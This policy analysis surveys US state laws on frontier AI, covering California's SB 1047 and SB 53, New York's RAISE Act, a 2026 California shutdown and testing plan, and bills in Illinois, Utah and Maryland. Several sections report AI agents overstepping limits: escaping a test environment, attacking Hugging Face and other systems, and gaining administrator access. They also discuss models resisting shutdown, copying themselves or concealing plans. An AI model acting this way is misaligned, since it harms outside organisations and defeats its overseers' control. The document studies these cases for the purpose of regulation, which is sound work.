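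Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In the San Francisco Public Press article *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) reported that tech industry lobbying had weakened the law and that its authors had traded away provisions on safety and liability.

### Two versions of the RAISE Act

New York legislators modeled the RAISE Act on SB 1047, according to *New York lawmakers send frontier AI safety bill to governor for approval* (Miller, 2025). Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat, led the bill in the Assembly, and his cosponsors included Republicans Michael Tannousis and Josh Jensen.

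The first round of bargaining took place before the bill passed. On June 3, 2025, the New York State Legislature printed a version that included annual outside audits, protections for employees who report dangers, and a requirement that companies write a safety protocol before training their first frontier model. The next version, printed on June 9, removed all three. It also made it harder to hold a developer responsible when another person used its model to cause harm. But the sponsors did not change the sentence barring large developers from deploying dangerous models. Both houses passed the bill on June 12, according to the legislative record in PolicyRisk's *New York S 6953* (2025).

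AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, contains the text they passed. Section 1421(2) barred large developers from deploying any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill defined "deploy" to include using the model as well as offering it to others, with exceptions for developing the model, evaluating models and complying with the law. So, like SB 1047, it covered much of a company's internal use. The attorney general could seek an injunction, or a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

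The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), published before Hochul had decided on the New York bill, listed this bar as the first major difference between that bill and SB 53. It classified the bar as a form of strict liability, which usually makes a company responsible even if it was careful. The sentence does not mention care, which gives this reading some support, but the word "unreasonable" would still have let a developer argue that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

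The legislature did not send the RAISE Act to Governor Hochul until December 9. She signed it ten days later under a common New York practice called a chapter amendment, in which the governor signs a bill as passed and the legislature promises to enact agreed changes in its next session. This practice gives a governor considerable leverage. If Hochul had vetoed the bill in December, its sponsors would have had to start again in January.

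The promised replacement, which New York's governor and legislature agreed on in December 2025, repealed the whole text that legislators had passed that June. It dropped the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk and narrowed "deploy" to exclude a company's own use of a model. It provided for fines but not injunctions, and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million.

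| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Vetoed September 2024 | Signed September 2025 | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Agreed December 2025, signed March 2026 |
| Developer must be able to shut a model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ban also covers internal use | Yes | No ban | Yes | No ban |
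| Annual outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | No |
| Injunctions | Yes | Only for whistleblowers | Yes | None provided |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Main test for coverage | Training cost above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on training | Revenue above $500 million |

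In return, New York's legislators got an office with power to write rules, a duty on companies to follow their own frameworks, and a casualty threshold lowered from 100 to more than 50. The replacement also dropped the language requiring that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the agreed version while calling for a federal law.

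The June text was due to take effect on March 19, 2026, ninety days after it became law, and Hochul did not sign the amendment postponing that date until March 27. Going by these dates, New York had a ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous frontier models for about eight days. Nobody is known to have enforced it, and every large developer knew that its repeal was coming, but no other state had enacted a law prohibiting the release of certain AI models.

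### Do stop powers always get bargained away?

Legislatures have twice passed provisions that could stop a model, and governors got rid of them both times. Two cases are weak evidence that every such provision will disappear before it becomes law, especially since the second depended on the first. By December 2025, Hochul had a signed California law to copy and could argue that companies should not face two sets of rules. Newsom had no such law to copy in 2024.

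The governor was the obstacle in both California and New York, where majorities in both chambers had accepted a ban on releasing certain AI models. This suggests that a state could pass such a ban under a governor who wanted it. Supporters in California could also bypass the governor with a ballot initiative. The California legislature could in theory override a veto, but it has not done so since around 1980.

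The history of audit requirements is another reason to doubt that bargaining over a bill settles an issue for good. Legislators in New York and California, the two states with the most at stake, both dropped them in 2025. New York's removed them from the RAISE Act in June, and California's removed them from SB 53 a few months later. Illinois then enacted an audit requirement in July 2026.

Stop powers have also come back, though so far only as proposals. A federal bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would provide for emergency orders when a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Newsom himself returned to shutdown rules in 2026. An emergency power is easier for a company to accept than SB 1047's release bar, because it applies only in a crisis and doesn't expose every new product to a lawsuit.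 But it lets officials decide whether to stop a model, which neither SB 1047 nor the RAISE Act did.

It is harder to judge what this history implies for a ban on superintelligence. A governor who refused a bar on release might be expected to refuse a ban, which is stricter because no safeguard would make the system legal. But SB 1047 would have created legal risk for products that companies were about to sell. A ban with a high enough threshold would not affect any current products, and companies that don't plan to build superintelligence might not fight it. The few that plan to build it would probably fight much harder than they did in 2024.

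### Was transparency a choice or a leftover?

Lobbying is only part of the explanation, because people also chose transparency on its merits. The working group recommended it after months of research, and Wiener added it to SB 53 only after its report came out. A legislature that knows little about what happens inside AI companies has good reason to find out before it decides what to prohibit. Bailey made much the same argument in his report for AEI.

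The sequence of events supports this account on the release bar. Wiener never put one in SB 53, so lobbyists did not have to remove it. Even so, the veto must have influenced him. Newsom had rejected the strong bill, so a sponsor who wanted his signature had a strong reason to follow the recommendations of Newsom's own panel.

Audits are a more revealing case because the experts and the industry opponents of regulation disagreed about them. The working group recommended outside assessment. The Assembly committee added annual audits to carry out that recommendation, and delayed them until 2030 so that an auditing industry could develop. Legislators dropped the audits anyway. Winshell's account of industry pressure can explain that decision in a way the working group's evidence can't.

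The same is true of incident reporting, which the working group considered essential for finding out where the state needs new powers. California chose to gather evidence before deciding on stronger measures, but legislators narrowed the reports meant to supply that evidence when they dropped property damage from the test for a loss of control.

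## How close is California to a power to stop frontier AI development?

By early December 2026, California had a detailed plan for stopping dangerous AI models but no legal power to carry it out. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown rule, in 2024, but he now wanted the legislature to go further than that bill by letting state officials decide when a model must stop. He changed his position after a summer in which AI systems attacked outside organizations during tests.

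### The summer incidents and the September order

In July, OpenAI was running experimental models as agents, AI programs that take a series of actions on their own. Hundreds of them escaped a research environment that should have contained them, reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed against OpenAI in November, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI maintains that it learned it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

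Bonta alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of code that many applications depend on, public information websites, and foreign government databases holding health records. In another incident, he alleges, agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. No court has yet tested these claims, but OpenAI has acknowledged the Hugging Face attack and called it a "warning shot", according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

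On September 18, Newsom ordered two state bodies, the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services, to recommend changes to state law by November 16. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he asked for outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks on the safety frameworks that SB 53 makes companies publish, a way to require a "kill switch", and incident reports covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Senator Scott Wiener welcomed the order and said his 2024 framework was still guiding policy.

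### State standards and outside testers

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated November 16, and Newsom released it two days later. Four outside experts advised the agency: professors Alondra Nelson, Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich, and former Google and Twitter executive Jason Goldman. The recommendations are not binding unless the legislature enacts them.

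SB 53 lets each company choose its own safety thresholds. Under the new plan, the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom's office describes the standards as applying to all AI developers, while UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, citing the Turkish news agency Anadolu, describes them as duties for major developers. Legislators would have to settle which developers are covered. This matters for superintelligence because a law with SB 53's revenue test would still not cover a heavily funded startup with no sales.

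The testers would be independent verification organizations, which SB 813 lets California recognize but does not require anyone to hire. The state would license them and could revoke the license of any that lost its independence or technical expertise. They would turn the state's standards into test procedures, get enough access to the models to run the tests, and give regulators their unredacted findings. Illinois, by contrast, does not ask its auditors to examine the models.

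The hard part is keeping auditors independent of the labs they evaluate. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the labs because they want to be invited back. The nonprofit newsroom CalMatters reported that the agency suggests the legislature consider having state officials assign evaluations, so that companies no longer pick their own examiners. That would remove the pressure Saurous described. A weaker law would let companies keep choosing and rely on the threat to revoke auditors' licenses, which would catch gross bias but probably not a habit of giving clients the benefit of the doubt.

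A bill would also have to specify what happens when a model fails a test. If the company only has to report the failure to the state, it can keep training while officials read the report. If the company must pass the test before starting the next stage of training, the state has something close to a licensing system, and the testers have more day-to-day power over AI development than any official with a kill switch.

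The agency also wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and within 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent. It would expand the list of reportable incidents as well. This matters more than the shorter deadline, which doesn't help if a company can argue that an event wasn't reportable, as OpenAI could with the Hugging Face incident. Contractors and former employees would gain the whistleblower protections that SB 53 gives to some current staff.

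### How an emergency shutdown would work

The shutdown power has drawn the most attention. In outline, it would work like this:

1. Before any emergency, developers prepare containment plans with their cloud providers. The plans cover halting training, disabling agents and restricting access to the model. Independent technical bodies test the plans regularly and check whether the model can resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers.
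2. When something goes wrong, the developer has the first responsibility to contain it.
3. The state can step in if the developer can't or won't act and officials have compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans will lose control.
4. Officials order the least restrictive measure that is enough to remove the threat.
5. The company must obey at once. It can challenge the order and ask a judge to suspend it, but the order stays in force unless the judge does so.
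6. Officials lift the order once the imminent danger has passed. The Office of Emergency Services then investigates and updates its safety guidance.

Much of the detail on containment plans comes from *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, a report in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. UA.News gave the fullest account of the evidence for an order, its review in court and how it is lifted.

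The fifth step departs most from earlier bills. SB 1047 would have required the attorney general to persuade a judge before anyone could force a company to stop, whereas this step would require the company to persuade a judge before it could start again. This matters most in the first day or two, when a company might otherwise keep a dangerous model running just by contesting the order. Health inspectors already work this way when they close a restaurant kitchen and hear the owner's appeal later. After that, much would depend on the judge, who would have to weigh technical evidence within hours while the company lost money.

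"Compelling evidence" needs a definition too. American courts are used to asking whether something is more likely than not, or whether the evidence is "clear and convincing", and a bill that used neither standard would leave the first judge to invent one. The phrase "state officials" also leaves open who signs the order. A governor would answer to voters but might have political reasons to act, and an emergency manager might hesitate to shut down one of the state's largest companies.

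Under the rule on least restrictive measures, most orders would not shut down a whole model. If AI agents were attacking a bank, officials might order the company to cut the agents' internet access and leave the chatbot running. Al Bayan reported that the agency regards a complete shutdown as a last resort.

This power would have little effect on an incident like the July attack. If OpenAI's account is right, the attack was over before the company knew of it, so nobody could have reported it in time for an official to order a halt. By the time the state heard, OpenAI had restricted access to the model involved, which would have made it hard to meet the condition that the developer can't or won't act. Bonta alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. Outside testers with continuing access might have noticed those signs, so the testing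 requirement would probably have done more good than the kill switch.

An order also depends on the company controlling the computers that run the model. If a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, or the model has already spread to servers the developer doesn't run, the developer can no longer comply. The agency conceded this difficulty, according to Al Bayan.

The timing of the shutdown power also makes it a weaker tool against superintelligence. Building a system that outperforms people at most tasks would remain lawful, and officials could act only once they had strong evidence of imminent danger. If a superintelligent system could conceal its plans, that evidence would probably arrive late or never. The power would be much more useful if there were warning signs like those seen in July.

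### Is a cap on recursive self-improvement a partial ban?

The recommendation closest to a prohibition would give the state authority to cap recursive self-improvement, which Newsom's office describes as happening "without human input". Companies would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, so officials could see how close each company is to recursive self-improvement.

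Going by Jefferson Public Radio's account of the September order, Newsom had not asked for such a cap. The cap's inclusion in the report is therefore a sign that the agency and its advisers were willing to limit how AI is built as well as how companies respond when it goes wrong.

A cap has advantages over the capability-based ban that Sanders and Casar proposed. Officials could enforce it before a dangerous system exists, because it restricts an activity rather than a finished product, and they would not need to decide how a model compares with people. It would also cover work that stays inside the company, which a ban on selling superintelligence would miss. If the quickest route to superintelligence is to have AI systems do the research, a strict cap would keep progress tied to the speed of human researchers and give testers time to examine each generation before it helped build the next.

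It is hard to measure how much computing a company uses to automate AI development. A company might have 100,000 AI chips, with 60,000 training its next model, 20,000 serving customers and 20,000 running experiments. AI agents designed half of the experiments and wrote much of the code for the training run, though engineers reviewed it. The company could count only the few hundred chips on which the agents themselves run, the 10,000 chips running experiments the agents designed, or those 10,000 plus the training run, for a total of 70,000. Each count is defensible, and a company facing a cap would choose the lowest. A disclosure rule would have to specify the counting method before a cap could be effective.

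A cap on the chips a company uses for automated research is also awkward to set, whether as a percentage or a fixed number. With a limit of 10% of its chips, a company could double its automated research by doubling its data centers. A fixed limit of 10,000 chips would prevent that, but it would allow more research each year as models improved. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, puts the doubling time for AI capabilities in software development at seven months, a rate that would mean more than tenfold growth in two years. Officials would have to keep lowering the cap just to hold the pace of automated research steady, and companies would contest each reduction.

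Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, propose a gentler way to pace AI. Governments would set thresholds for when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. A company that crossed one would face incentives to move resources from its riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. Fist and Khan are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments might implement it badly. They are also more confident that automated research is coming than about how much it would speed up AI. If the speed-up were small, a cap would slow useful work and do little to prevent superintelligence.

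Even a well-measured cap would fall short of a ban. The definition covers only research done without human input, so a company might keep an engineer in the loop to approve each step and argue that its research was never recursive. A statute could close that gap by also covering research with little human input, and by counting approvals as human input only if they ever changed anything. It could not easily stop people from building superintelligence more slowly, with human researchers, bigger training runs and AI tools that stay under the limit.

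The cap is also discretionary. Al Bayan described it as a power to restrict automated research that carries catastrophic risks, so officials would have to find such a risk before imposing a cap, and they could later raise it or never impose one. This makes it weaker than Ro Khanna's planned federal bill, which would start from a prohibition. A California cap set at zero, with no provision for lifting it, would come close to a ban on one route to superintelligence, but a cap that officials can adjust would mainly limit the pace of research. The cap would apply most securely to work done in California, and it is unclear what would happen if a company moved its research elsewhere.

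### The ballot initiative that went further

Ten months before Newsom's plan, a proposed initiative with Attorney General file number 25-0034 offered a stronger one. It would have created a California AI Safety Commission with seven appointed members. *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026), a January 20 review by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, describes how the proposal would have worked.

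The commission would have regulated companies that do substantial AI research in California, exceed a threshold for valuation, capital raised or spending, and control AI systems above a capability level set by the commission. It could therefore have regulated a heavily funded startup with no revenue. Each company would have needed a plan to protect the public from job losses, safety risks and loss of human control. The commission would have certified these plans annually and could have revoked a certification.

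Companies would also have had to notify the commission before expanding their systems' capabilities, and the commission could have delayed an expansion in limited circumstances and for limited periods. No official in any state has a similar power. The commission could have used it before a more capable system existed and without an emergency, but any delay would have had to end, so this too was a form of pause.

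Fines could have reached 20% of a company's California revenue for certain violations, and executives could have owed up to $1 million for each knowing violation. Certain willful and knowing conduct would have been a felony, punishable by two to six years in prison. Fines based on California revenue would have had almost no effect on a startup with no sales, so the criminal penalties would have mattered most for such a company.

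| | SB 53 (in force) | November 2026 recommendations | Initiative 25-0034 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is safe enough | Each company | The state sets baseline standards | Commission certifies each company's plan every year |
| Outside scrutiny of models | Not required | Required at every stage | Commission audits and certified evaluators |
| State order in an emergency | None | Yes | Yes |
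| Limit on development before an emergency | None | Authority to cap recursive self-improvement | Authority to delay capability expansions |
| Status in early December 2026 | Law | Awaiting a bill | Not enacted |

It is unclear who was behind the initiative, or at what point it failed. The Legislative Analyst's review is a routine step before supporters may collect signatures, so it is not evidence of public support. The measure did not become law, since California still had no power to order a shutdown when the agency wrote its report in November.

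The analyst expected the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, generally covered by fees on the companies. The effect on tax revenue was a larger uncertainty, because companies might have moved their research or changed how much they invested. California depends heavily on income tax from well-paid residents, so legislators considering any of these powers would take that warning seriously.

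The next regular opportunity for supporters of a ban to try the same route is November 2028, because California puts initiatives on the ballot only at November general elections in even-numbered years or at special statewide elections.

### What the attorney general can do already

On November 16, the day the agency finished its report, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the community. California governments have used it to make paint companies pay for removing lead from homes. Bonta wants an injunction, civil penalties and an order to remove the danger.

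The suit tests whether a court can use general state law to change how a company develops AI, which it cannot do under SB 53. Bonta's theory covers training and testing before any release, the period about which SB 53 gives the state the least information. He argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight, and he avoids the language of runaway machines. A judge could rule on that claim, as on a claim that a factory stored chemicals badly, without taking a view on superintelligence.

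If Bonta wins, a court might bar OpenAI from testing certain models without specified safeguards. That could halt some work for months. The order would not be a ban on superintelligence, because it would bind only OpenAI, which could resume once it met the conditions. Bonta told TheWrap in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, but he would have to bring and prove a separate case.

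Lawsuits are also slow. Bonta filed four months after the Hugging Face attack, and he blames OpenAI for part of the delay. He alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. According to NPR, OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. SB 53's incident reports probably weren't giving the state this information if it took an investigation to get it, though those reports are confidential and go to a different office.

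OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major lab has identified. He has a point about fairness, given the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta. His complaint is also an argument for a statute, since a law would put the same duties on every lab at once.

### The case against a shutdown power

In his 2024 veto message, Newsom warned that SB 1047 might curtail "the very innovation that fuels advancement". That objection applies less to an emergency power, because a company whose models never cause alarm would pay only to prepare and test its containment plan.

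A wrongful shutdown is a more serious worry. Hospitals, banks and software companies use frontier models in their daily work, so a shutdown could harm people who had nothing to do with the threat. The least-restrictive rule and quick access to a judge reduce this risk, and experienced testers would too if officials could consult them within hours. But the state would be making its first such decision under great pressure, with little precedent, and possibly against the advice of the model's developers.

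Officials might also abuse the power. Fist and colleagues argue that any intervention should avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused, and a kill switch controlled by an ambitious governor is an obvious risk. Court review would deal with an order issued for bad reasons, but it would do much less about a private threat to issue one, because a company might give in before any judge heard of it. A law could reduce this danger by requiring officials to promptly publish each order and the evidence for it.

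The main developers reacted mildly in November, before there was any bill text. Tino Cuéllar, Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, who helped lead Newsom's working group on frontier AI in 2025, said the company was encouraged by the report's approach to independent evaluation. His published remarks did not endorse the kill switch. In response to the lawsuit, OpenAI said it would work with Bonta's office on strong and practical standards for the whole industry. Both companies have committed to outside evaluators, so a fight is more likely over the shutdown order and the cap on automated research. It will probably start when the wording is public.

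### Can the legislature act in time?

Newsom wants the law passed before he leaves office in January. On November 23 he announced that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days (Saxena, 2026, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). The newly elected legislature convenes on December 7. By early December, no bill containing the recommendations had come to public notice.

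The state constitution makes his timetable very hard to meet. In a regular session, neither chamber may hear or vote on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, unless three-quarters of the members agree to waive the rule. Without a waiver, a bill introduced on December 7 could not be heard until January 7, three days after Newsom's term ends on January 4.

A special session would avoid the waiting period, which applies only to regular sessions. Newsom floated the idea in September and was still leaving it open at the end of the month, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. But special sessions that begin in December tend to run past the new year. The one he called in 2022 on oil company profits opened on December 5 and produced a law at the end of the following March.

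Xavier Becerra, the Democrat who won the November election, is therefore more likely to be the governor who signs a shutdown law. CalMatters reported that Becerra has promised to work quickly with lawmakers on a statute that provides "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". That is a firm commitment to two of the recommendations, but it does not mention mandatory testing or the cap on recursive self-improvement, the two that would affect companies every day. He may support them too, but a new governor who needs a quick success could easily pass the popular shutdown authority first and leave the harder parts for later.

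The legislature has also lost Wiener, its most experienced author on the subject, whom voters elected to Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress. He has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation there. Senator Jerry McNerney is an obvious candidate to take over, since the recommendations build on his SB 813.

A California bill needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber to take effect immediately. Democrats held two-thirds of both chambers before the November election. A bill that passed with a smaller majority and that Becerra signed in the summer of 2027 would take effect on January 1, 2028, the same day as Illinois's audit requirement.

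## Which other states could act, and where are the votes?

California's officials have the most detailed plan for stopping dangerous AI models, but any state could use its police power to pass a ban. Whether a state could do so soon depends on how much business AI companies do there, whether the legislature and the governor would both support a ban, and how many weeks the legislature has to vote on it. Support is the hardest of these to judge, because legislators of both parties have voted for AI safety bills by wide margins, but governors or the White House have weakened or stopped several of them.

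### New York after the RAISE Act

New York has more power over AI companies than any state except California. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have offices in New York City, and a company that lost access to the state would lose about 20 million potential customers. In 2025 the state's legislators passed the RAISE Act, which barred the release of unreasonably dangerous models, before Governor Hochul had it rewritten. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she first proposed replacing the whole bill with the exact wording of California's law, and legislators then bargained some stronger measures back in.

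Hochul has since moved toward the legislators. On September 21, 2026 she announced that the state would study whether to require a kill switch for AI systems. A reporter asked whether she regretted weakening the RAISE Act. She didn't answer directly but said the law could be stronger and that the state could act in the next session, according to *霍楚推進AI安全法 擬研究「緊急關閉機制」* in the Chinese-language newspaper World Journal.

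Two of the act's sponsors already had proposals. State Senator Andrew Gounardes, a Democrat, had introduced one bill requiring annual independent audits of large developers and another letting the state set minimum standards for their safety frameworks. Both were in committee in September and lapse when the legislature's two-year term ends on December 31, so he will have to reintroduce them. Assemblyman Alex Bores wanted companies to hand over more data and favored wider monitoring and safety testing of models.

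The bill on minimum standards could matter most for superintelligence. If the state set the standard instead of each company setting its own, it could require companies to show that people would stay in control of a system before training it. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system, that rule would work like a ban until somebody learned how.

Hochul's decisions this fall give some idea of what she would sign:

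- On October 28 she signed a law against "unsafe" features in companion chatbots that talk to children, such as claiming to be a real person or encouraging secrecy. The attorney general can sue, and the penalties can include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data, according to AP's *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026).
- On November 20 she vetoed a bill requiring AI platforms to warn users that their output may be inaccurate. WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026) reported that the legislature had passed it almost unanimously, and that trade groups representing OpenAI, Meta and other companies had lobbied against it.
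- On November 24 she signed a five-year ban on toys that contain AI chatbots.

The toy ban shows that New York will take a whole class of AI product off the market as a precaution. But such a law is much easier to pass than a ban on superintelligence, because an inspector can tell whether a toy contains a chatbot, and toymakers have less influence in Albany than OpenAI or Google. The chatbot law is more useful to someone drafting a ban, because from 2027 it will let New York ask a judge to shut down a chatbot for manipulating a child. The RAISE Act provides only for fines, even if a frontier model escapes its developer's control.

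If New York legislators won't override Hochul on a warning label, they are unlikely to do so on a superintelligence ban. They had far more than the two-thirds majority needed to override her veto of the label bill, but its sponsor, Assemblymember Clyde Vanel, said he hoped to negotiate a compromise with her office next year. Lobbying may not have decided the veto, since Hochul objected that the bill covered artistic work that isn't meant to be factual, which might violate free-speech protections.

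Hochul's views change with public opinion. In WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026), Campbell, a public radio reporter, described how she went from promoting AI to presenting herself as a skeptic. In May she ruled out a full moratorium on data centers, but a few months later she imposed one of up to a year and campaigned on it. Legislators had passed a stricter version, which she has until the end of December to sign or veto.

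### The attorney general's new unit

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, is building the staff to enforce a stronger law. In September she urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal conduct through a confidential portal. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower rules, so the portal is the state's main way of hearing from people inside the companies. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* lists the laws James said she might use, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That act could apply when a company's AI agents break into someone else's systems.

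On November 17, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit (ASSET). It will lead RAISE Act enforcement, give technical help to investigators across her office and develop policy proposals, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The unit appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, and James was still hiring its lawyers in late November (Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026)).

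The unit can't stop a company from training a model, because James can only enforce existing laws. But a legislature considering a ban would want to know who could investigate a training run and prove a violation in court, and New York may have such people in a year or two. The unit can also propose policy, which gives legislators a source of drafts that doesn't depend on the governor.

### The New York City Council hearing

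New York City has considered rules that go further than the state's. On October 5 its Council held a hearing with 14 panels of witnesses, and the city said no other government had held one like it. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September drew wide attention to the risk of losing control of AI, told the Council it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control on the current path. Former researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave similar warnings.

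New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked company representatives to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, said she didn't know and that 1%, 10% and 20% would all be unacceptable. She said companies should not train models unless they could make an extremely strong case that people could keep those models under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026).

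Dwyer's answer is more useful than Menin acknowledged. Dwyer was describing what companies should do voluntarily, but a state could write her standard into law and have someone other than the company judge whether it had been met. A company then could not lawfully start training a superintelligence until it had shown that it could control the result. No state imposes such a condition on training.

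The New York City Council was considering ten AI bills. They included disclosure rules, third-party approval for AI systems in the city, and a share of any fines for whistleblowers. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* also describes a proposal for a kill switch run by the city. None of these proposals would prohibit superintelligence. Third-party approval comes closest, but it would apply to systems in the city, so a developer could train a model elsewhere without it.

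New York City would struggle to enforce strict rules. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business, declined to attend a Council hearing on AI despite a subpoena, and the city took legal action, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. A company facing a city ban could argue that the RAISE Act already makes frontier AI a state matter. The Council's main advantage is that it meets all year, so it could vote when the state legislature is out of session.

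### Illinois

Of the three frontier AI laws, Illinois's is the strictest and passed most easily. SB 315 drew nearly unanimous support from Republicans and Democrats, according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*. Six months earlier, the president had warned states against regulating AI. The bill's sponsor, Democratic Senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the AP that Illinois is "pretty independent."

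Timing probably explains much of the wide margin. By the time Illinois voted, California and New York had enacted most of the text, so companies would have to comply with it anyway. The main new requirement was the annual audit, and a Republican legislator could vote for that without being accused of stopping AI development.

If Illinois went first, a ban on research would change little, because none of the leading AI companies has its headquarters there. The state would need a supply ban or a business-wide ban, backed by its market of more than 12 million people, and its legislators would have to vote for one without knowing whether any other state would do the same. But if New York or California passed a ban, Illinois would be likely to copy it, and might well add something stricter, as it did with audits.

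### Utah and the "unfixable" bill

Utah is the best test of whether a Republican state could pass a law on frontier AI. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked in sales at Google, sponsored HB 286, the AI Transparency Act. Its computing and revenue thresholds, and its requirements to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, were almost the same as those in California's SB 53. The bill would also have required a child protection plan from companies whose chatbots had a million monthly users and might attract children, and it would have given whistleblowers a right to sue.

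A Utah House committee approved HB 286 without dissent. On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote in a one-sentence letter to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, that the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported that the bill then died in the Senate. Fiefia, its sponsor, has said that he withdrew it. Both accounts can be true, since sponsors often withdraw bills that the leadership won't bring to a vote.

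The letter had no legal force, but it worked because Republicans run the Utah Senate and did not want a public fight with a Republican president. The White House offered no amendments. If it considers a transparency law beyond repair, it would presumably fight a ban much harder, and a Republican majority would be under more pressure to drop the ban.

On June 23, Fiefia beat a sitting senator, Dan McCay, in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Voters may have had many reasons for choosing him, so the result doesn't measure support for HB 286. But it should reassure other Republicans that opposing the White House on AI need not end a career. If Fiefia also wins the general election, he will join the chamber where his bill failed.

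He plans to bring the bill back in the 2027 session. At a panel in Washington on December 1, he said that Utah lawmakers were considering mandatory audits and looking for a way to require them without expanding government (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also said that states should keep authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government dealt with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A ban on superintelligence would target that kind of risk. The Republican legislator best known for AI safety is willing to make companies disclose their plans, but he has given no sign that he would support a Utah ban on superintelligence.

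Other Republican legislators have deferred to the president more openly. Florida's House refused to advance an AI bill backed by Republican Governor Ron DeSantis. Speaker Daniel Perez explained that Trump had made clear that regulating AI was a federal job. The bill mostly concerned children and chatbots, which are among the least controversial subjects in AI law.

### Maryland and the governors' group

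Maryland's governor, Democrat Wes Moore, proposed rules for advanced AI companies in a framework published on September 22, before the legislature had written anything. WMAR's *Governor Moore unveils Maryland AI plan* reported that the rules could include safety testing, independent audits, whistleblower protections and incident reports, and that parts of the plan would need the General Assembly's approval. Much of the rest of the framework dealt with workers, schools, rent-setting software and the use of people's likenesses.

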